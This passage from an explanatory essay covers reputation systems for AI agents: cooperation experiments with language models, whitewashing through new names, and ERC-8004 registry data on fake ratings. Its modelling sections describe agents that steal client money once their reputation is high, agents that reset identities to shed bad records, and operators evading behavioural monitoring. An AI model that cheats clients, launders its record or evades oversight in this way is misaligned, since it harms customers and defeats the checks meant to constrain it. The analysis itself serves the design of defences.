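Helping a stranger in the donor game, unlike agreeing on a name, means giving up resources. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, gave each of 12 agents 10 units of a resource and paired them at random for 12 rounds. The donor decided how much to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. Agents switched roles every round and never met the same partner twice, so a recipient could not repay the donor.

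A donor did see some of the recipient's past conduct. In one sample prompt, an agent with 74 units meets one with 56 that gave away 60% of its resources in the previous round. Suppose the donor gives half, or 37 units. The recipient gains twice that, 74 units, and now has 130. Their combined total rises from 130 units to 167, but the donor is left with only 37. It benefits only if its partner in the next round sees that it gave 50% and responds generously. This is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others.

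After 12 rounds, the half of the agents with the most resources survived into a new generation. Six new agents joined them, and each wrote a strategy after reading the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous on average, while GPT-4o agents became less so and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents changed little. All three models are now old, and Claude's results varied between runs. Cooperation grew in the three runs where Claude agents started by giving away 50% to 54% of their resources on average, but failed in the two where they started at 44% and 47%.

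The record showed the recipient's last gift, what the partner who received that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps. This can help a donor tell whether a recipient who refused to give had refused someone generous or someone who never gives. When Vallinder and Hughes cut the record to one step, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the modest growth among Gemini agents disappeared.

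Every agent in a group ran on the same model, and each kept its name for the whole game, which ruled out whitewashing.

### The same partner or a visible past

Newer work has mixed different models in one population. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where individual and collective interests conflict. They told each agent to maximise its own points and compared several arrangements that might help agents cooperate. In the repeated games, each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

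The table gives the average result for each arrangement. A score of 0 means agents did as well as if everyone had defected, and 1 means they did as well as if everyone had cooperated.

| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| One round, with no record | 0.07 |
| Same partner each round, with past moves visible | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's recent moves visible | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with earlier partners' moves also visible | 0.23 |
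| A mediator that plays for anyone who delegates to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts that pay or charge players for their moves | 0.80 |

Without any of these arrangements, the newer models almost always defected. They did much better when they kept meeting the same partner, so recognizing a returning partner may be valuable even when nobody knows who that partner is. Seeing a new partner's past helped less. Tewolde and colleagues proved that rational players could sustain full cooperation under either arrangement if they can see far enough back, so the gap comes from the models' behavior rather than a limit of the rules. The size of the gap is uncertain because each of the two scores has a margin of error of about 0.14.

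More information about strangers also seemed to make results slightly worse, the opposite of what Vallinder and Hughes found. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly. The two teams used different games and models, and the difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is small compared with the margins, so it is unclear whether agents benefit from knowing about a partner's earlier partners.

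The agents responded more strongly to bad records than to good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Agents had no history only in the first round, when all of them were in the same position, so the second result may just mean that they were more willing to cooperate at the start, not that they preferred a blank record to a good one.

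Contracts and mediators worked best, but both depend on someone to carry out what was agreed. In the experiment, the software enforced every payment. On a forum, a contract with an agent is worth little if nobody can find the operator or principal who owes the money.

### Model labels and hidden instructions

Some information about identity can harm cooperation. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) put 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families in two cooperative games and a reasoning test. When agents could see one another's model family, they split into clusters that preferred their own family, although nothing in the tasks rewarded this. They also used 55% more tokens, the units of text that models process, to reach a decision. Hiding the labels prevented both effects. A site could therefore help agents recognise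 a returning partner without telling them which company's model the partner uses.

An agent's instructions may matter more than its model. In Bin Tareaf's repeated prisoner's dilemma, average cooperation ranged from 0% to 100% across the twelve models, and none fell within the 20% to 50% range typical of people. Two models that had always cooperated stopped entirely when Bin Tareaf gave them a self-interested persona. Swapping the order of the two possible moves lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one model. On an open site, operators nobody can identify write these instructions, so a good result with one model and one prompt is weak evidence of how visiting agents will behave.

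### Gossip and liars

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether strangers can cooperate without an official record if they gossip. In their donation game, a donor could accept a loss to give a recipient a larger benefit. Agents alternated between the two roles and never met the same partner twice. Only the two agents in a pair saw what the donor did, but in one version of the game the recipient then posted a public message about it, in a tone ranging from praise to harsh criticism.

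In theory, gossip makes helping worthwhile if agents care enough about the next round. A donor that refuses to help keeps c points, but if everyone reads about the refusal, the donor loses the b points it would have received in the next round. If an agent values a point in the next round at a fraction γ of a point now, it should help when γb is at least c. If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, γ only needs to be at least 0.2.

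Zhu and colleagues proved that, without gossip, self-interested players would never help. This does not contradict Kandori's and Ellison's results, which concern groups whose members can meet again. An endless game in which no pair meets twice needs infinitely many players, so the distrust that a defector causes may never spread back to that defector.

The experiments mostly fitted the theory. Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, while GPT-4o mini helped 36% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8%. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.1. The lower figures were unstable across the five runs of each test. When agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even with gossip. This could be a problem for agents that exist only for one errand, since they have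 no later rounds in which a good reputation could benefit them.

The content of the messages also mattered. When Zhu and colleagues replaced them with a bare 1 or 0 without explaining which was good, cooperation fell sharply. Agents therefore needed a shared convention before a reputation could mean anything. The agents in this experiment all read the same messages, whereas participants in a large forum see different threads and may disagree about who deserves help. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) cites a 2018 analysis by Hilbe and colleagues, which found that well-known rules for judging reputations can become unstable when private, noisy information leads members to form different opinions of the same person.

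Most of these experiments include no outsiders who profit by deceit, but Zhu and colleagues added some. In one test, an agent never helped anyone and posted nothing, and the others helped it less as reports of its conduct accumulated. In another, two attackers helped no one, praised each other and falsely accused the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the gossip with their own experience and discounted false accusations.

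A site like Moltbook could have far more liars than the two in the experiment, because one party could run many accounts. Agents on Moltbook also rarely returned one another's comments, so they had little experience to check gossip against. The attackers in the experiment had to keep their names, whereas on an open site they could escape a bad record by returning under a new name.

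## A model of reputation when names can be replaced

A forum can keep a perfect record of everyone's conduct and still fail to deter cheating if cheaters can register again under new names. This problem is known as whitewashing, and Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied it in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* using a game among strangers. They were thinking of people on auction sites and support forums, but the game only requires players that want to earn points and can change their names for free. Economists have since built on it to study AI agents.

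### A game with optional names

Each round, software randomly pairs the members of a large group to play a prisoner's dilemma, as in Kandori's and Ellison's games. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. If only one player defects, the defector gets 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of players leaves for good and the same number of new players arrives. If 5% leave each time, a player stays for 20 rounds on average.

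Everyone can see what each name did in every earlier round, but a player may take a new name before any round, and nobody can then distinguish that player from a real newcomer.

If players had to keep their names, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone would cooperate, except against a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A cheater would gain 1 point, then lose 2 in the next round. When players can replace their names freely, a cheater escapes this punishment by returning as a newcomer.

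The group could instead punish everyone once anybody cheats, but a single mistake would then end all cooperation, as in Kandori's and Ellison's games. Ellison's remedy, which is to start trusting again, works only if most rounds pass without a mistake. In a group of 100,000 players who each make one mistake in 10,000 moves, only about one round in 22,000 would be free of mistakes.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues". In some rounds, chosen by a public random signal, established players defect against newcomers, who are expected to cooperate anyway. A newcomer who does so counts as established from the next round.

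If 5% of players leave each round, established players need to collect dues in about 54% of rounds. Suppose a player cheats to gain 1 point, planning to return under a new name. She has a 95% chance of still being in the game next round. If the group is collecting dues then, she loses 2 points by meeting an established player (a 95% chance) or 1 point by meeting another newcomer, whom she could otherwise have exploited. Her expected loss is 0.95 × 0.54 × (0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1), or about 1 point, which cancels her gain from cheating.

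This arrangement preserves most of the benefits of cooperation. The average score falls from 1 point a round to about 0.97, or to 0.89 if 20% of players leave each round. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large group with occasional mistakes. Unless established players expect to earn sufficiently more than newcomers, somebody will cheat and start again under a new name. Letting established players take from newcomers creates that gap with the least overall loss, because part of what the newcomers lose goes to the established players.

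Collecting dues only after a round in which somebody cheated would be fairer, since honest newcomers would usually escape them. But in a large group, somebody defects by mistake in nearly every round, so newcomers would nearly always owe dues.

Real communities treat newcomers in similar ways. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's check to clear before shipping, and traders of Magic cards who expect the person without a reputation to send their card first. They also quote a news report about an online support group for parents of premature babies. After someone deceived the group for months, it began checking that members really were such parents, and the atmosphere of suspicion put some newcomers off.

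### What a waiting period costs

A simpler example shows how the cost to newcomers grows with the temptation to cheat. Suppose a trader earns 10 a period from honest trade and values earnings 5% less for each period she has to wait for them. Her discount factor is then 0.95, which could reflect impatience or a 5% chance of leaving each period. If she stays honest, her earnings from the next period onwards are worth 0.95 × 10 ÷ (1 − 0.95), or 190, to her now.

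She can also cheat once and return in the next period under a new name. In this market, every new name earns nothing for k periods and then 10 a period like any other. Changing names therefore cuts her future earnings from 190 to 190 × 0.95ᵏ, so cheating costs her 190 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

An honest newcomer faces the same wait. Without it, her earnings from her first period onwards would be worth 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200, and the wait reduces that value by 200 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ).

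| Periods without earnings | Cost to a returning cheater | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57.3 | 60.3 |
| 8 | 64.0 | 67.3 |
| 19 | 118.3 | 124.5 |
| 20 | 121.9 | 128.3 |

If cheating yields an extra 60 at once, the wait must last at least eight periods to deter it. For a gain of 120, the wait must last at least 20 periods. No wait can deter cheating for a gain above 190, because even a cheater who never earned anything again would lose only 190.

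The eight-period rule reduces an honest newcomer's earnings by about a third, and the 20-period rule reduces them by nearly two-thirds. If the rule works, nobody cheats and then returns under a new name, so almost everyone who serves the waiting period is honest. The market can't exempt honest newcomers, because a cheater could claim the same exemption.

Waiting periods are less useful against agents that people set up for short errands. If a trader has a 50% chance of leaving after each period, her future honest earnings are worth only 0.5 × 10 ÷ 0.5, or 10. Even a lifetime ban would not deter her from cheating for a gain of 11.

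### Entry fees and deposits

A site can charge for each new name instead of making newcomers wait. In the example, a returning cheater would pay the fee one period after cheating, so the fee must be at least 60 ÷ 0.95, or about 63. That is nearly as much as an honest newcomer loses by waiting eight periods, but the fee goes to somebody, while the value of trades missed during a waiting period is lost.

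Friedman and Resnick considered sharing the fees among all current players, so that an average player would eventually get her money back. People who left early would still lose money, and others might stay just to collect their share. If the site kept the fees or gave them to charity, these problems would disappear, but some honest people couldn't afford to join.

Differences in wealth make it hard to choose a fee. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a stay is worth at most 10 points. For a wealthy player, each unit of the fee is worth a hundredth of a point. To deter her from cheating for 1 point, the fee must be about 111 units, allowing for the one-in-ten chance that she leaves before she has to pay again. For a poor player, each unit is worth a point, so she would give up 111 points to join for a stay worth at most 10. Agents' operators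 differ in wealth at least as much, from hobbyists to large companies.

A deposit is fairer to honest newcomers than a fee because they get it back when they leave. It can also deter misbehavior that brings larger gains. To deter misbehavior that gains a trader more than 190, a fee would have to exceed 200, which is more than honest trade is worth, so no honest trader would pay it. She might be willing to leave a deposit of 200 if she could do without the money for a while. However, someone has to decide when a trader has misbehaved and should lose the deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees partly because nobody has to make that decision.

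### One name per person

Friedman and Resnick's other remedy is the irreplaceable pseudonym, which a trusted intermediary issues at most once per person in a given arena, such as a group of related forums. Players may still use ordinary names, but others defect against anyone who does, so everyone has a reason to take an irreplaceable one. Punishing a cheater for only one round then works again, and newcomers don't have to pay dues.

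The intermediary doesn't need to know which name it has issued to whom. Friedman and Resnick explain this with an envelope lined with carbon paper. A player writes her chosen name on a sheet, seals it inside and signs the outside with her real name. The intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet. She then opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to other players. Software can do the same with a blind signature, in which the player disguises her new encryption key by multiplying it by a random number, has the intermediary sign it, and removes the disguise.

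The protection is incomplete. If she uses her new name immediately, the intermediary can guess that it belongs to the latest applicant. She could also get extra names by borrowing other people's identities, although most people would be reluctant to lend theirs.

The site must also decide how large an arena should be. If one name covers every auction site, a cheater can't escape by moving to another, but observers can link purchases a buyer would rather keep separate. Personhood credentials apply the same idea today. For agents, the single name would probably have to belong to the operator, since one person can run thousands of agents. An operator's agents would then share one record, and a ban for one agent's misconduct would remove them all.

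### When more business means more temptation

In the waiting-period example, cheating yields the same amount however good the trader's reputation is. In practice, a well-known trader usually handles more of other people's money and so can steal more. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* lists building up a reputation and then exploiting it, perhaps repeatedly, as a separate attack called oscillation.

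Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model an AI agent that sells a service and can replace its name. They describe its reputation with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level measures how good its ratings are, and the maturity measures how much evidence supports them. In their calculations, the agent's business, as a fraction of the maximum, is the square root of level times maturity. An agent with a level of 0.9 and a maturity of 0.1 gets 30% of the maximum business. If its maturity rises to 0.9, it gets 90% with the same ratings.

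Each period, the agent can work honestly and earn a fee on its business, or steal part of the money it is handling. If it steals, it pays a fixed cost to re-enter the market and starts again with a low level and maturity. A better reputation therefore increases both the future fees a thief gives up and the amount it can steal.

Gatta and colleagues found a simple condition for which effect is stronger when reputations change very slowly and there are no deposits. Let θ be the share of its business that the agent can steal, f the fee as a share of business, and β the discount factor. The temptation to steal grows with the agent's business if

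θ(1 − β) > f.

Dividing both sides by 1 − β gives θ > f ÷ (1 − β). The right-hand side is the present value of earning the fee on one unit of business forever, so the temptation to steal grows with reputation if stealing from that unit is worth more than those fees. With θ at 0.7, f at 0.06 and β at 0.9, the future fees are worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 from stealing, so temptation grows. If β is 0.95, they are worth 1.2, so a better reputation makes stealing less attractive.

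The condition alone doesn't determine when stealing becomes worthwhile, because that also depends on the cost of re-entering under a new name. In one of the paper's examples, β is 0.9 and the maximum business is 1. Re-entry costs 0.05, and a new name gets business of 0.01. For an agent with business v, honest work is worth 0.6v. Stealing is worth 0.7v, minus 0.05 for re-entry, plus about 0.005 from future fees under the new name. Stealing therefore pays once v exceeds about 0.45, or 45% of the maximum business. Smaller agents stay honest because re-entry would cost them more than they would gain by stealing.

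Now suppose the agent must deposit 10% of the business it handles and forfeits the deposit if it steals. Stealing then yields 0.6v before the cost of re-entry. Tying up the deposit costs the agent 3% of the deposit each period, which lowers the value of honest work to 0.57v. Stealing would pay only if v were above about 1.5, which is impossible, so this fairly small deposit removes any incentive to steal.

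These calculations assume that reputations barely change, so someone who takes a new name never wins back their business. If they could recover quickly, stealing would probably be more attractive and the deposit might have to be larger. Gatta and colleagues solved the full model numerically and found that the simple formula becomes less accurate as reputations change faster.

In the numerical results, the incentive to steal also depended on how much reputation an agent kept afterward. Agents generally had less reason to steal if they had to start again under a new name than if they could keep the old one with a lower rating. If each new rating has a weight of 10%, an agent with a score of 0.9 that gets a zero for stealing drops only to 0.81, which may be good enough to keep most of its customers.

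Larger deposits also make honest work less profitable. Gatta and colleagues showed that this gives honest agents less reason to invest in good service, and they recommend the smallest deposits that still deter theft.

*Tempting the Agent* is a theoretical model with illustrative numbers and no field data. It assumes that agents weigh long-run profits correctly and that nobody fakes ratings. Records from a working market could help test it, such as those from ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register and rate agents. Another approach is to simulate a market. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), a language model acting as a seller with many bad reviews must say whether it would reset its identity, though its answer may differ from what it would do with real money at stake.

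### Why a lasting name may not be enough

The remedies so far aim to make agents keep their names or lose something by dropping them. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that even an agent with a permanent name can't support a reputation system. The title refers to dissociative identity disorder, in which one person has two or more personality states. They compare rating an agent to giving such a person a credit score, because the name stays the same but whoever acts under it may change.

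They argue in part that an agent's past behavior doesn't predict what it will do, since its model, instructions, tools and memory can all change while its name stays the same. The company that provides the model may even update it without notice. Existing identifiers therefore track an agent's name rather than the components that determine how it behaves.

Hu and colleagues also argue that an agent doesn't feel sanctions. A person who loses customers or friends suffers and remembers it, but a language model's internal settings don't change while people use it. If an operator writes in the agent's prompt that it has been punished, the agent might produce a convincing apology, but it will retain nothing of the punishment once someone clears the prompt.

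They add that agents can build a good record cheaply by making many small trades at high speed. This is a problem for any site that measures dues by the number of trades. In the example, eight periods without earnings deter a cheater because she gives up real income, but an agent could complete eight one-cent trades in seconds.

Hu and colleagues are too pessimistic about Friedman and Resnick's result, however. They write that cooperation collapses when people can freely replace their names, but Friedman and Resnick proved that most of it can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment at first. The claim about sanctions also needs qualifying. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, most models helped strangers far more often when others could read about their conduct. The agents didn't need feelings for this to work, as long as their prompts told them what their reputation was worth. But an operator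 could remove that information or tell the agent to ignore it.

### Constraints imposed in advance

Hu and colleagues propose limiting what agents can do instead of rating them afterwards. Their system would use cryptography to tie an agent's identity to its model, instructions, tools and memory. Changing any of these would trigger a new evaluation and reset the agent's reputation. Software would also compare the agent's actions with a declared description of what it is supposed to do, and would restrict the agent or shut it down if it departed from that description. For example, if marlow_7's operator had declared that the agent only gives advice about inverters, the forum's software could block a message asking for someone's address.

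This would protect the woman on the solar forum without her having to judge marlow_7's record. It would also work against an agent that doesn't care about its reputation. But somebody has to write the rules, run the monitoring and recognise forbidden requests phrased in ordinary language. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that operators may learn to evade the monitoring, and they present the proposal as a change of approach rather than a finished design.

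They also leave open how large a change should reset an agent's reputation. OpenClaw agents write to their memory files every day, so a system that counted every change would reset their reputations daily. Even occasional resets could be expensive. If an operator in the waiting-period example upgraded her agent's model and had to go eight periods without earnings, she would lose 64, as much as a returning cheater would. She might then put off an upgrade that would make the agent safer.

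### Sanctions on the operator

The best reply to Hu and colleagues is that the agent doesn't have to feel the sanction if its operator does. In both economic models, cheating is deterred because someone loses money. The operator usually receives the agent's earnings and chooses its model and instructions, so she has both a reason and the means to keep it honest. Hu and colleagues argue that companies can have reputations because their owners, managers and employees suffer when a company does badly. An agent with an operator can have a reputation for the same reason.

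A changing agent is then less of a problem, though a bad change may still hurt customers before the ratings reflect it. Restaurants also keep their names when they replace the cook, and an owner who expects a bad cook to drive customers away has a reason to choose carefully.

Hu and colleagues accept that this works for today's commercial services with identifiable operators. Sites can extend it to anonymous operators by requiring deposits, because a site can keep the money without knowing whose it was. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make running many false identities uneconomical, but they regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation. That distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust an agent.

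The reply fails if the operator has nothing to lose. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous, had apparently left no deposit and did not depend on the account for income, so neither bad ratings nor a ban would have hurt them much. A deposit also fails to deter misconduct if the agent can gain more from it than the operator would forfeit, or if nobody detects it.

Sanctions are also less effective when the operator has little control over what happens. Suppose a shop's agent hires a delivery agent, which hires a third agent that steals a parcel. The shop's owner may take the blame even though she didn't know the third agent existed. Hu and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. Penalising her could still make her choose delivery services more carefully, but she couldn't foresee everything they do.

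In some cases, there may be no one left to sanction. Hu and colleagues give the examples of abandoned agents that are still running, agents created by other agents, and agents that pay for their own computing. They expect such cases to become more common but don't estimate how many there are now. A site could still confiscate such an agent's deposit, which would leave the agent with less money to operate. If the agent doesn't then change its behaviour, the site has to block it or limit what it can do.

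## ERC-8004, a public registry where anyone can register and rate agents

Gatta and colleagues' model leaves out fake ratings, which are a serious problem in registries that follow ERC-8004, a proposed standard for listing and rating AI agents. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 agent identities on blockchain-based markets by October 2026.

### Three registries

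A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can alter or delete its entries. Anyone can create as many accounts, called addresses, as they like, and whoever holds an address's secret key controls it. The ledger also stores programs called smart contracts, and anyone who uses a contract to record something pays a small fee. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain of this kind. BNB Smart Chain and Base run the same sort of contracts for lower fees.

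De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed the standard so that agents from different organisations could find and hire one another without already trusting each other. Their draft describes three registries, each a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes the agent.
- The reputation registry handles feedback from the agent's clients.
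- The validation registry records independent checks of the agent's work. A checker might put down a deposit and run the job again, or supply proof from secure hardware that the agent ran as claimed.

The draft suggests stricter checks when more is at stake, so a medical diagnosis would call for a stricter check than a pizza order. It leaves outside services to turn feedback into scores, separate systems to handle payment, and each validation service to set its own penalties for dishonest checkers. Users also have to confirm for themselves that the web domain listed for an agent belongs to it.

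The contracts went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no working validation registry on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain or Base as of 13 May, so clients there could consult only the ratings.

### One agent from registration to rating

Suppose the advertising agency that runs marlow_7 registers it on Base as a paid adviser on solar inverters. The identity registry issues a token with the next free number, and whoever holds the token owns the agent. The agency publishes a file with the agent's name, a description and the web addresses where other agents can reach it, and stores a link to the file in the token. The agency can also give the agent a separate key for daily use. According to Ethernal, a vendor of blockchain software, someone who steals that key does not gain ownership of the identity.

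A homeowner's agent finds marlow_7 in the registry and asks it for a diagnosis. The server replies with a price of 50 cents. The homeowner's agent signs a payment in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and a third party submits the payment to the blockchain. This way of paying for a web request is called x402. The ERC-8004 contracts play no part in the job or the payment.

The homeowner's agent then sends the reputation registry a score of 95 with two labels, such as "quality" and "diagnosis". It can add a link to a file containing proof of payment, but the contract does not require or check this proof. The contract only checks that the rating does not come from marlow_7's owner or an address the owner has authorised to manage the agent. The agency can get round this by creating another address, sending it a few cents for fees and using it to give marlow_7 a score of 100.

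Under a stricter rule in the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a job authorised that client to leave feedback. This would have stopped rivals from posting false complaints about jobs they never ordered, but an agent could still have authorised fake clients of its own. The deployed contracts do not include this rule.

The agency could also sell marlow_7. BuildBear's *ERC‑8004* explains that the token's owner can transfer it, and the buyer gets the ratings too because they are attached to the agent's number. Clients can check the ledger for a transfer. A change of language model is harder to notice because the model is not part of the agent's signature, as a developer pointed out in the *ERC-8004* thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum.

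### Registrations without services

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and rating on the three blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. The registries on BNB Smart Chain and Base opened a few days after Ethereum's.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a description file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
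| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median fee to post a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents appear to be placeholders, although the share depends on how "placeholder" is defined. About a quarter have no link to a description file. Only about 7% have a valid file that lists at least one service, and the share with a working service may be lower, since the classification relied on what the files declared. Most files on BNB Smart Chain are valid, but many are copies. One description of a trading agent, with minor variations in wording, appears in 49,187 registrations, almost all on that chain.

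Some bulk registration has an innocent explanation. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to other addresses. But a client who wants to hire an agent still has to search through many entries that offer nothing.

### How the study found coordinated reviewers

A new address has no money to pay fees until somebody sends it some. Xiong and colleagues looked up who first funded each reviewer, then who first funded that funder, and so on. They treated reviewers whose money led back to the same source as part of one suspected group.

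This method can link people with no connection to each other. For example, two customers who withdraw money from the same currency exchange could have the same first funder. Xiong and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the percentages of flagged reviewers are uncertain.

The behaviour of the largest groups is better evidence, because independent customers would be very unlikely to act the same way. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers linked to one funder posted 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that chain. Nearly three in four of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, the researchers traced 80 reviewers to one operator who had funded them through a smart contract. Each reviewer gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards.

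Coordinated ratings can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. Among agents rated by both flagged and unflagged reviewers, the flagged ratings raised scores by a median of 11 points on Ethereum, but lowered them by a median of 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain and 0.2 on Base. Some groups may therefore be attacking competitors or running automated tests of thousands of agents, rather than praising their own. Even if a tester is honest, ratings from its 20 addresses should not be counted as the opinions of 20 separate customers.

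On each chain, at least 98.7% of ratings had neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever made the type of USDC payment that x402 uses. The few payment proofs there did not help identify honest ratings, because flagged reviewers submitted 92.6% of the ratings that included one, the same share as for ratings without any evidence.

### Why averaging cannot repair the scores

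The reputation registry does not store an overall score for each agent. Clients can ask it for the average of selected ratings, but those ratings may measure different things, because the standard lets reviewers use the same field for a mark out of 100, a response time or an amount of money. An agent with an uptime of 99%, a response time of 340 milliseconds and a 1 for being reachable would get a meaningless average of about 147. Filtering by label only partly solves this, because some reviewers use the label "review" for marks out of 5 and others for marks out of 100.

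One extreme rating can also move an average as far as the attacker likes. Suppose an agent has four ratings averaging 80, and its operator wants an average of 90. A single rating of 130 is enough, since (4 × 80 + 130) ÷ 5 = 90. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero, and the contract accepts values of far greater magnitude.

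Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but the operator could still post several fake ratings. In the example, the operator would need four ratings of 100 instead of one of 130. Xiong and colleagues found that one extra rating of 100 was enough to bring the median agent rated on a 100-point scale to an average of 90. Posting that rating costs $0.0027 on Base, where the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70.

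Extreme ratings affect the median less than the average. Xiong and colleagues recommend using either the median or an average that leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. But an attacker can still control the median by posting more than half of the ratings. Even for the agent with 1,552 ratings, this would cost only about $4 at Base's median fee.

A more complicated formula would not solve the problem either. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that any scoring rule that treats all accounts alike is vulnerable to Sybil attacks, unless it gives every account the same score. Suppose a rule calculates scores only from who gave what rating to whom. An attacker can copy every account and repeat every rating among the copies. The copy of the top agent then has the same pattern of ratings as the original, so the rule must give both the same score. Even an attacker who started at the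 bottom would now own an agent tied for first place. Repeating all 122,798 ratings on Base would cost about $330 at the median fee, plus the cost of registering the copied agents.

A rule can avoid this result by starting from particular accounts the client already has reason to trust. An attacker who copies those accounts cannot make the client trust the copies. ERC-8004 allows such a rule because a client that asks for an average must list the reviewers to include. Its designers expect other services to work out which reviewers are reliable, but Xiong and colleagues found no such services in place.

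### Requiring payment and grouping reviewers by funder

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a real payment or a completed task that the contract can verify, but they have not tested this. It would require better payment records, because several agents may share a wallet and some payments go through a common account. Of 669 Base ratings that cited an x402 payment, 668 cited payments into the same escrow contract, which holds clients' money until a job is done, so the payment record alone does not identify the agent that did the work.

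Even with verified payments, marlow_7's agency could have a fake customer pay marlow_7 50 cents, leave a rating of 100, and then use the same 50 cents for the next fake customer. Each rating would cost only the transaction fees. Payment would be a stronger barrier if some of the money went to someone the attacker does not control, such as the registry.

This rule would make it harder for new agents to earn ratings, because they couldn't collect them by doing free work. Clients who paid by card would also have no blockchain payment to cite.

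Xiong and colleagues also propose grouping reviewers by their source of funds and capping each group's influence. Suppose 80 reviewers with the same funder each give an agent 100, and three unconnected clients give it an average of 60. The average across all reviewers is about 98.6, but it falls to 70 if the group of 80 counts as one reviewer.

This cap is also untested, and it would be difficult to apply to currency exchanges. An attacker could fund each fake reviewer with a separate withdrawal from an exchange. Exempting exchanges would let those reviewers escape the cap, but treating all of an exchange's customers as one group would leave honest newcomers who got their first funds there with almost no influence.

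### AgentValve and a limit of $40

AgentValve limits how much money clients can risk instead of trying to work out which ratings are honest. It keeps a network in which each link records how much one participant trusts another, in dollars. A client can pay a stranger only if chains of these links connect them and have enough unused trust to cover the payment.

Suppose a fraudster controls two seller accounts. Dana trusts one for $25 and Eli trusts the other for $15. No other honest participant trusts any of the fraudster's accounts, so honest people have extended them $40 of trust in total. The fraudster then adds a thousand fake accounts that all trust one another for $1 million each.

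Farah trusts Dana and Eli for $30 each, and her agent tries to pay one of the fake accounts $50. Every chain from Farah to that account must enter the cluster through Dana's link or Eli's link. Dana's link can carry $25 and Eli's $15, for a total of $40, so AgentValve refuses the payment. The million-dollar links don't help because they all lie beyond those two.

If Farah's agent tries to pay $30 instead, AgentValve can send $25 through Dana's link and $5 through Eli's. It reserves that trust until the job is settled, which leaves $10 for everyone else. Honest clients together therefore can't have more than $40 at risk in the cluster at once, whether it contains two accounts or a thousand. If they had relied on ratings and allowed up to $40 for each well-rated account, the thousand fake accounts could have received $40,000.

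If Farah reports fraud, AgentValve permanently removes the $30 of trust that supported her payment, and the cluster's limit falls to $10. If she is satisfied, it restores that trust and adds a direct link of $30 from her to the seller, raising the limit to $70. A fraudster could do good work first to steal more later. If Farah does not report the fraud before the deadline, AgentValve restores the $30 of trust and the fraudster can steal another $30. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the system limits how much clients can lose at one moment but not over time.

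Fraudulent clients can also hire honest sellers and then give them bad feedback, which destroys trust along the chain. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of chains. If a chain can have at most six links, fraudsters who have paid honest sellers $10 in total can destroy no more than $50 of trust between honest participants. They can also tie up trust for a while by starting payments and not giving feedback. The paper discusses ways to reduce this problem but does not solve it.

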